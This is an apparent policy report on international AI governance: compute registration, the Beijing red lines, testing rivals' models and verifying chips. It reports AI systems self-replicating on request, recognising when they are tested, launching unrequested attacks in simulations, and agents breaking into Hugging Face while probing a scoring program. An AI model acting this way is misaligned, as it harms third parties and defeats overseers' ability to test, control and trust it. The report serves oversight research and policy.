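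| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ | Serious incidents and, from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶, and revenue above $500 million for registration | Which large developers operate there, incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China's filing rules | Public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Details of the algorithm and a security assessment | In force since August 2023 for generative AI |

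Biden's order came closest to what the scientists had asked for in Oxford, since it covered both training runs and data centres, but it lasted less than fifteen months. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 as voluntary. Trump's order invites companies to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before a wider release, and selects those models by their cyber capabilities instead of their training compute. It also forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance, according to Defense One (2026).

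States have filled part of the gap. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state registers companies rather than training runs, which the scientists wanted registered. Its rules for new models apply when a developer deploys a model, so officials may hear nothing specific about a training run while it is under way.

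California has no register of runs either. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies checking their claims. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which compares the state laws, notes that Illinois will also require independent audits.

The EU requires notice earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen while training is still being planned. The Act presumes that a model that reaches the threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer may argue otherwise.

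China has had filing rules for longer than the American states, but its authorities use them to learn about services offered to the public, especially those that could influence opinion. A company that trains a very large model and uses it only internally doesn't have to file it under these rules. The Chinese signatories were therefore asking their government for something new, and there is no clear sign that it has since adopted a compute threshold.

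Federal law could still change. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

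### From registers to declarations

Even a perfect domestic register would cover only companies under that government's jurisdiction. If the United States and China wanted to limit dangerous training together, each would also need to know what the other's developers were doing.

A declaration between states would probably need two lists. The first would give the location and capacity of large computing clusters, which Biden's order required their owners to report. The second would give the developer, expected compute and dates of each training run above an agreed threshold.

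Each list would help to check the other. Suppose a government declares a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 30 per cent of its capacity, the cluster performs about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough for two runs at Biden's threshold. If the government declared no large runs in that period, its rival could ask what the chips had been doing. They might have been serving customers. The rival couldn't confirm this from paperwork alone, so engineers are working on technical checks inside chips and data centres.

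The two governments could exchange these lists directly or send them to an international body. A direct exchange is easier to set up, but it would give each country's intelligence services everything the other declared. An international body could keep the details secret and report only whether the figures were consistent, a little like the authority that was to read the sealed seismic boxes in 1962. It would also be an obvious target for spies. The Congressional Research Service already sees a risk in storing sensitive details of American models on federal systems, and a database of rival countries' plans would be an even more attractive target.

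China has a strong reason to refuse to register training runs or report computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through offshore partners. An honest declaration would show Washington which partners to cut off. China could reasonably fear this, because members of Congress from both parties were pushing for stricter chip export controls in November 2026. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about inspectors in 1962.

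Offshore training also makes it unclear who should declare a run. A Chinese company might rent chips in one country from an owner in another. If states declare only the data centres on their own territory, China's list would leave out much of its most advanced training. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The United States would then have learned about some Chinese runs without asking Beijing, and China would have received nothing in return.

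The United States would have its own difficulties. Without a compulsory federal register, a president could not promise China a complete list. New York will soon know which large developers operate there, but a state can't negotiate arms control with China. American companies would also object to telling Chinese competitors the timing and size of their next model. Security officials might not want to hand over a list of the country's most valuable data centres.

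IDAIS has only partly addressed this step. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the September 2024 Venice meeting, calls for an international body as an initial way to coordinate. It also suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. This would give governments a reason to adopt similar rules at home, but the statement doesn't specify which facts about a training run one government should give another.

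Treaty proposals from outside the dialogues go further. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would need to be told about every training run above the threshold, so joining the treaty would in effect mean declaring those runs. Governments that object to declaring runs would presumably object more strongly to letting foreign institutes pause their companies' work.

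The thresholds in such proposals also differ greatly from those in current law. Those that Scholefield and colleagues review start at 10²¹ operations, which a small, one-billion-parameter model would reach after about 170 billion tokens. One draft treaty would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations outright. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would already be illegal under that treaty after its first stage of training, when it has not used enough computing power for New York's law to apply.

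A more modest start would be to exchange only the number and approximate size of large runs, perhaps after they had finished. This would reveal less about offshore suppliers and future products. Beijing might still see it as the containment attempt Kimmel warns of. Chinese co-authors would help most with such a proposal, but the registration passages of the Oxford and Beijing statements don't contain one.

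### The four questions

Officials could propose domestic registration without the dialogue, and American officials had done so before the Oxford statement appeared. The dialogue added the support of respected Chinese scientists, who wanted the same from their own government. Officials find it harder to propose declarations between states, because doing so sounds like a demand for secrets. A joint text suggesting what such a declaration could contain might therefore have been more useful than another call for domestic registration.

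The scientists called on governments to act and said roughly what developers should register. They did not say how large a model or training run had to be before it required registration, when developers had to register it, or what would happen to developers who didn't. Leaving out a size threshold avoided an argument and kept the text from going out of date. But officials could not apply the text until they had chosen a threshold, and most of the political disagreement is about that choice.

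Methods for checking reported compute were partly ready in 2023. Anyone with a developer's records could calculate how much compute a training run had used, and large data centres are difficult to hide. But a regulator would mostly have had to trust the company's own figures, and nobody had a tested way to confirm from outside a rival's data centre which training runs had taken place there.

Governments have adopted several forms of reporting, but the most complete version is no longer in force and none requires declarations to a rival. Little connects these laws to IDAIS. The American order came first, and the EU could not have taken its compute threshold from the Oxford statement, which mentioned only capability. The clearest personal link is Hadfield, who took part in the Oxford and Beijing meetings and was one of the four experts behind California's recommendations of November 2026. She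 had co-written the case for registration before the first meeting, so her later advice is better evidence of her own influence than of the dialogue's.

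## Red lines for AI behaviour and how rivals could check them

A government can learn from a register of training runs that a powerful model exists, but not how the model behaves. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 also listed five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Since then the phrase has come into use at the United Nations, and testers in several countries have measured some of the listed behaviour. But by early December 2026 the United States and China had not jointly adopted any of the five lines, and nobody had the job of deciding whether a system had crossed one.

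### The five lines

AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, counted 24 signatories of the Beijing statement. They included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and some British government officials, which puts the meeting somewhere between Track II and Track 1.5. The list itself is only a few sentences long:

| No AI system should... | Words that need defining | What the line limits | Evidence of a breach | Who holds the evidence |
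|---|---|---|---|---|
| be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | "improve", "approval", "assistance" | Ability | A working copy made in a test; records of who approved an improvement | The developer, or anyone who can run the model |
| take actions to unduly increase its power and influence | "unduly", "power" | Action | Logs of a system gaining money or access that its task didn't need | The developer and the customer using the system |
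| substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" | Effect on users | Trials comparing people who work with and without the model | Developers and government weapons experts |
| be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" | Ability | A simulated attack, or a real one that investigators trace to a model | The developer and the victim |
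| be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | "consistently" | Ability | Different behaviour in tests and in ordinary use | Mostly the developer |

Self-copying looks the easiest to test. In December 2024 Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. The Meta model made a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials and the Alibaba model in 90 per cent. Read literally, the Beijing text requires both approval and assistance. The researchers had asked for the copies but had not helped to make them, so on that reading the models crossed the line. Many people would hesitate, though, to call it a breach when a model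 copies itself on request.

The first red line also covers a system that builds a new one at least as capable as itself. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. A manager's approval of a project may not count as explicit approval of every improvement the model makes along the way.

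"Unduly" is the least helpful word on the list. An agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) increases its power when it rents more computers to finish a job, and so does a trading program that makes a profit. A workable version might forbid a system from acquiring money, access or permissions beyond what its operator authorised. To check compliance, an investigator would need to see the system's logs and the operator's instructions.

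For weapons, it is hard to define how much help is too much, and for whom. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments may be right, but a rival government would want to know how "significantly" differs from "substantially". It might have trouble finding out, because a good test reveals which steps in making a weapon the examiners think are hardest. The reference to the weapons conventions doesn't help much, since those treaties bind states and an AI system can't violate them in the legal sense.

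The other four red lines depend on the one against deception, because a good result in a test of hacking or self-copying means little if the model can hide its abilities. The word "consistently" presumably means that an occasional false answer does not cross the line, but the text sets no rate. Evidence of deception is also hard to collect, because successful deception looks the same to the tester as safe behaviour.

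Three of the five lines say that no system should "be able" to do something. A rule about ability lets testers find a breach before anyone gets hurt, but it could also forbid useful systems, since a model that can exploit security holes can help engineers close them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The underlying model might well have been illegal under a rule about ability, but OpenAI could have cited the refusals in its defence if the rule covered only actions.

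The Beijing list also words its red lines as rules for AI systems, which can't sign a treaty or pay a fine. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, who work at two research centres in Beijing, discuss constraining both advanced AI and the "AI actors" behind it. A law would also need to bind those actors, by turning "no AI system should" into a duty on whoever trains, keeps or releases a system.

### Why behaviour is harder to check than objects

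An AI model is harder to recheck than a country's missiles, which an inspector can count and then count again a year later. A model is a set of files, and its developer can copy them to another data centre, change the model's behaviour with further training, or keep a separate version for internal use. A test result therefore applies to one version with one set of tools and safeguards, and may be out of date within weeks.

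Tests also sample only a small part of what a system may do. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in any one run. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* independent runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a tester sees no breach in 1,000 runs, the model's breach rate, *p*, could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 runs about 5 per cent of the time. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, about 3,000 of them could end in a breach.

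Recent British results show how much the number of test runs matters. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester limited to twelve runs would almost certainly have seen the behaviour at least once in Astra, but would have missed it in Sol about 46 per cent of the time.

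These calculations hold only if the model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Then only 100 of the 1,000 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3 per cent to about 3 per cent.

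A rival is also unlikely to hand over its model, because anyone with the weights can use it, study it or remove its safeguards. Even a tester who can only ask the model questions may learn a lot about it, and could use the answers to train another model.

Access to models is also unequal. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so American testers can examine them without permission. The US government's testing institute did this with DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported that they were less secure than American ones. Chinese testers can't examine the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models in the same way. The Chinese government could reasonably object to an arrangement that opened only one side's models to inspection, and could easily dismiss the American findings as advertising.

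### Ways to test a rival's model

The most direct method would be for national institutes to test each other's models before release. Testers would need to run each model many times, preferably without the safeguards developers add for the public, and ideally read its reasoning. AISI's work on Astra shows that a foreign government's institute can do this. The British and American institutes had tested models together in 2024, including one from Anthropic.

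That access depends on politics even between allies. In 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Washington was reluctant to let Britain test these models, and would presumably be far more reluctant to let China do so. The American institute is also small, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report in La Nación.

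A neutral tester could run the tests and tell both governments only the verdict. It would need the same access as a rival's institute, staff both sides trusted, and very good protection against spies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants his country to be an "honest broker" in writing principles for advanced AI, but Beijing would probably not accept a close American ally as a neutral tester. No such body is known to have tested a leading model for two rival governments.

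Secure joint evaluation is meant to avoid the need for a trusted examiner. The developer puts its model into a sealed computing environment, the tester adds its secret questions, and only results that both have agreed to release come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in for Claude. The pilot showed that the basic arrangement works, but a much larger model that operates a computer for hours would be a harder test. Both sides would also need to trust the chips and confirm that the sealed model is the one the developer uses.

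Agreed test suites require the least access. Each country runs the same tests on its own models and reports the results. This depends on honest reporting, and developers who know the questions in advance may train their models on them. Shared tests could still settle many disagreements that come from different methods. Seven months after the Fudan team announced that models had crossed the self-copying line, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own assessment of leading models. It put most of them in its safest category for self-replication and found none beyond a red line. The two teams tested different models in different ways, so both could be right about what they measured. Hostile governments could disagree at least as easily as these two laboratories in the same city.

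In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested one of Meta's open models on subjects such as general knowledge and answering in several languages. These subjects were much safer than weapons or self-copying, and China did not take part. Agreed tests are probably the best place for Washington and Beijing to begin, because neither would have to show the other a secret model.

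Governments might also check how developers work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process of developing and releasing models can be constrained in ways that others can verify and audit. An auditor could establish whether a company ran the required tests, who approved a release and whether anyone ignored a warning. This information is in ordinary records, which are easier to inspect than a model's tendencies. But a developer can follow a careful process and still produce a model that crosses a red line.

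### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

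This was clearly a cyberattack, and on most readings it was autonomous, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that its staff had asked the agents to hack something and that the isolation had failed. This affects how much blame the company deserves, but it doesn't mean a person directed the attack.

The harm is more difficult to judge. The Beijing line requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" but gives no sum, and nobody had agreed whether the cost of an investigation or the loss of customers' trust would count. The words "be able" make a breach easier to establish, because agents that can break into a company like this without instructions could probably have done serious damage if they had tried. The line had very likely been crossed if it is read as a limit on ability, but someone who reads it as forbidding only attacks that end in serious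 losses could call the intrusion a near miss.

Nobody had the authority to choose between these readings. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents had been doing. METR's study of the agents' reasoning presumably relied on those records. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an inquiry, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). American authorities can compel an American company to give evidence, but a Chinese investigator would have had to rely on what the companies and outside experts chose to publish.

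If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, American officials might at first have suspected a state attack, and the logs that could clear the Chinese government would have been in China. An agreement on cyberattacks would therefore need rules for preserving and sharing logs as much as a better definition of "serious".

### From Shanghai to the Global Call

The IDAIS scientists took up red lines again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes a meeting on misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The participants asked governments for "Global Verifiable Red Lines". They addressed one weakness of the Beijing list by asking for lines about behaviour that account for both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. Separating ability from inclination is useful for a case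 like Astra, because a tester can measure an ability with the safeguards off and then see how often the model uses it unprompted.

The Shanghai signatories also wanted a coordinating body with technical expertise to work on common tests and disclosure. This was an improvement on Beijing, where the scientists had called for methods to "operationalize" the lines but did not say who should do this work. The Shanghai signatories still did not specify how often a system may misbehave before it crosses a line. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* notes that they also called for research on systems that are safe by design, which would reduce the need to catch bad behaviour afterwards.

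Two months later, on 22 September 2025, three organisations launched a public campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and CHAI, the Berkeley centre that had helped hold the first IDAIS meeting. The campaign asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that would build on existing frameworks and companies' promises. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reports more than 200 supporters, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and a deadline of the end of 2026.

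Unlike the IDAIS statements, the campaign's call set a deadline, but it left the choice of red lines to governments. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers most of the Beijing subjects and adds autonomous control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and human rights. It also calls some "applications, capabilities and behaviors" unacceptable, three categories that would need different kinds of evidence. A longer list attracts more supporters but gives rival governments more to disagree about.

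By the first anniversary, two of the organisers were concentrating on one danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which AI Safety Connect wrote with CeSIA and The Future Society, urged governments to limit it. The first Beijing red line had also addressed self-improvement, and companies were doing much more of it by the time the statement appeared.

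### Company and Chinese frameworks

Companies have more detailed red lines than governments do, but they treat them differently. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In practice, reaching a threshold usually requires the company to add safeguards. When Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, the company restricted the model's cyber abilities and released it.

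A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is a good argument for internationally agreed red lines, because a company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to keep loosening its own.

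On the Chinese side, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that should stop a system's development or deployment. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control, so it partly overlaps with the Beijing list. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee issued the second version of a national AI safety framework, which also warns of AI escaping human control. Neither document is binding law.

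The Beijing statement called on developers to demonstrate "convincingly" that their systems would not cross the lines, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Developers now publish many test results, but they don't have proofs for their largest models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If AISI is right, a strict regulator applying the Beijing standard might have to refuse to permit the next generation of models.

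### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Global Call's deadline was a few weeks away, and there was no agreement of the kind it had asked for. Governments had signed several other texts that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Who agreed | What they agreed on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 22 leaders, mostly European | Companies should test models before release; states should explore an institution for standards and verification | Thresholds; the US, China, Britain and France |
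| 25–26 September | US and China | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for incidents | Any limit on behaviour |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | A common evaluation framework; developers able to shut models down | A list of forbidden behaviour; the US and China |
| November | Trump and Xi | Humans always involved in military decisions made using AI | A written text |

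The September appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), comes closest to the scientists' plan for enforcement. It describes an institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) records the UN secretary-general's support. But the leaders asked states only to "explore" such a body, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they left the thresholds for later negotiation. The leaders mentioned AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real systems but did not name an incident.

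The Government of the Netherlands calls the November text the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), while the Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It may be confused with the 2018 cyberspace declaration. The developers that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. That promise would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were in an internal test. The signatories also agreed to share evaluation tools and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, which would be a first step towards an agreed test suite.

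*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA still thought the text was too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The two main rivals, the United States and China, had put less in writing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that their new dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the official wording from both governments, which mentions neither red lines nor verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch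 New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging methods could lead to common tests, but it does not commit the two countries to the same standard.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This may be the closest thing to a new red line, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it. If his account is complete, the principle now extends well beyond the nuclear decisions in the Lima statement, but it is even less precise about what it requires.

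Washington was more willing to sign a text about protecting its technology. In November it joined the UAE and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which covers AI infrastructure, supply chains and know-how, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Trump still opposed international controls on AI itself.

Burnham hopes the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" that November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its main aims as human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. AISI was to publish proposed technical standards first. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico, reports that no substantive move is expected when Britain takes over the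 chair in Miami in December. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

### Can a ban come before its definition?

A sceptic would say that "no undue power seeking" is easy to support because it doesn't specify which behaviour it forbids. Each government can sign and then decide that its own systems comply. The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking was open to similar disputes.

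The UN talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging example. Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, goes back to 2013, when a human rights expert raised the danger of weapons that choose targets automatically. Thirteen years later there is still no binding treaty, and the negotiations have suffered another setback. Dwan and Goldberg also discuss how differently governments perceive the risks of AI, and better wording won't remove a disagreement about which risks matter.

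Supporters of red lines reply that agreement on a prohibition can come first. Governments banned biological weapons, for example, without first agreeing how to verify the ban. According to HOLO, when the Global Call began, CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that governments that still disagree about how to use AI should at least agree on what to forbid. A general ban may also give officials a reason to fund the technical work of defining it, and it makes an open breach more embarrassing.

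International criminal law offers some support for this reply. In 1998 the treaty that created the International Criminal Court listed aggression among the court's crimes but left the definition for later. States agreed on a definition in 2010, and the court gained the power to try the crime in 2018. The prohibition came first, but for twenty years nobody could be tried for breaking it, and AI developers are changing their systems much faster than that.

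The reply is therefore convincing only if somebody is responsible for finishing the definition. The Beijing scientists wanted tests ready before there was a "meaningful risk" of systems crossing the lines. The Hugging Face attack suggests that, for cyberattacks at least, that risk already exists. A small agreement on one line, with a named group of testers and a date for the first common test, would probably be more useful now than another statement covering all five.

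### The four questions

Officials had already proposed red lines for particular uses of AI, such as the applications the EU bans. A ban on systems with certain abilities is more awkward for Washington or Beijing to propose, because it could restrict their own companies and intelligence services. The Beijing scientists could jointly suggest such a ban without either government appearing to concede anything. Others were also warning Chinese leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, spoke publicly that summer about losing control through recursive self-improvement.

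The Beijing text named the forbidden behaviour but didn't define when a breach begins. Its only figure was in a request that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Its other demands were more practical, such as requiring developers to prove their systems safe. The Shanghai text improved the design by considering a system's ability and inclination together, but a regulator would still have to set the numerical thresholds.

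Methods for checking red lines were partly developed in 2024 and have improved since. Testers can now measure hacking and self-copying in controlled conditions, and AISI has shown that a foreign institute can test a leading model before release. Nobody has shown that these methods work when rivals check each other, or when a model can detect that it is being tested. Deception and power seeking remain the hardest to measure.

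Governments have been readier to use the term "red lines" than to adopt specific ones. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk joined Guterres in asking for them in September 2026. IDAIS plausibly contributed, since CHAI links its first meeting to the Global Call. Chinese officials also attended the Beijing meeting, and Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* relays the view that their attendance signalled tacit endorsement. Tacit endorsement is well short of adoption, and no government text from autumn 2026 credits the scientists' list.

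## Checking AI computing through chips and data centres

Rivals can rely on a register of training runs, or a red line, only if each can check what the other's computers are doing. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 recognised this but gave it one short passage in their statement. Researchers outside the dialogue have written hundreds of pages on how such checks could work. By late 2026 they had practical ways to count the chips in a declared data centre, but no tested way to prove to a rival what those chips had computed, and only limited ways to find undeclared data centres.

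### The passage in the Venice statement

The text IDAIS published describes verification that would develop in stages. At first, new methods would let states check a developer's test results and confirm that it had put in place the safeguards from its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Later, the methods might let states check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Eventually, states could combine independent audits, software audit trails, and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or around AI chips that report or limit the chips' use.

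The scientists' proposal does not specify what an audit trail should record, which chips need the mechanisms, or who would read the results. Their firmest request was for governments, companies and philanthropists to pay into Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. They also wanted international teams to build and stress-test the methods together, so that every side would trust them.

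### What a state would need to check

Much of the detail that the Venice statement lacks was already in print. Eighteen months earlier, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, had described a full system for checking training runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) later divided the problem into four parts. A state would need to confirm that its rival's models were trained as declared and that they have the claimed properties. It would also need to account for how the rival's known chips were used the rest of the time, and rule out hidden chips. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller projects would stay private.

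In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimated how long each method would take to develop. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on secretly breaking an agreement.

### Counting the chips

An inventory of advanced AI chips is easiest to start at the factory, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow it through packaging, shipping and sale. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would have to explain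 its disappearance.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million more to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. It could locate only 15 per cent of all the chips in a specific building, though it looked only for large sites.

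Owners would therefore have to declare most existing chips themselves. A complete inventory would also reveal to a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is, which raises the same problem for China as declaring its training runs.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location against an inventory, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

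Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the chip's answer reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, at 300,000 kilometres a second, so a verifier can be sure that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond answer shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is more than 1,800 kilometres away, although it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. A slow answer shows much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds may be far away or may be nearby on a poor network. The verifier therefore needs servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

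Estimates of how soon this method could work depend on who might try to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think the United States could use it against smugglers within about a year. They estimate it would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, because they doubt that current chips could protect their secret keys from a determined government. The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

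### Recording what a chip has run

The same secret key can support attestation, in which a device signs a statement about what it is or has run. Companies already use attestation to confirm that a computer started with genuine software. Shavit wants AI chips to produce evidence about training as well.

Software built into the chip would pause the chip's work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. It would then compute a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents. The chip would store the hash, and the owner would keep the copy. Months later, an inspector could read the hash and ask the owner for the matching weights and records of the training that produced them. This would show that the chip had held that part of the model when the copy was made.

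Shavit acknowledges that the software has no simple way to tell AI training from the work that climate scientists and others do on the same chips. Until it has one, some chips would need exemptions, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner allowed others to monitor. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's security features, so inspectors would still have to examine some chips for tampering.

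A newer proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025), would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second "guarantee processor" that monitors it. If someone tried to open the box, the device would erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign valid statements. Designers could also make it destroy the AI chip. The processor could enforce rules as well as record activity, for example by letting the chip run only while it has a valid licence.

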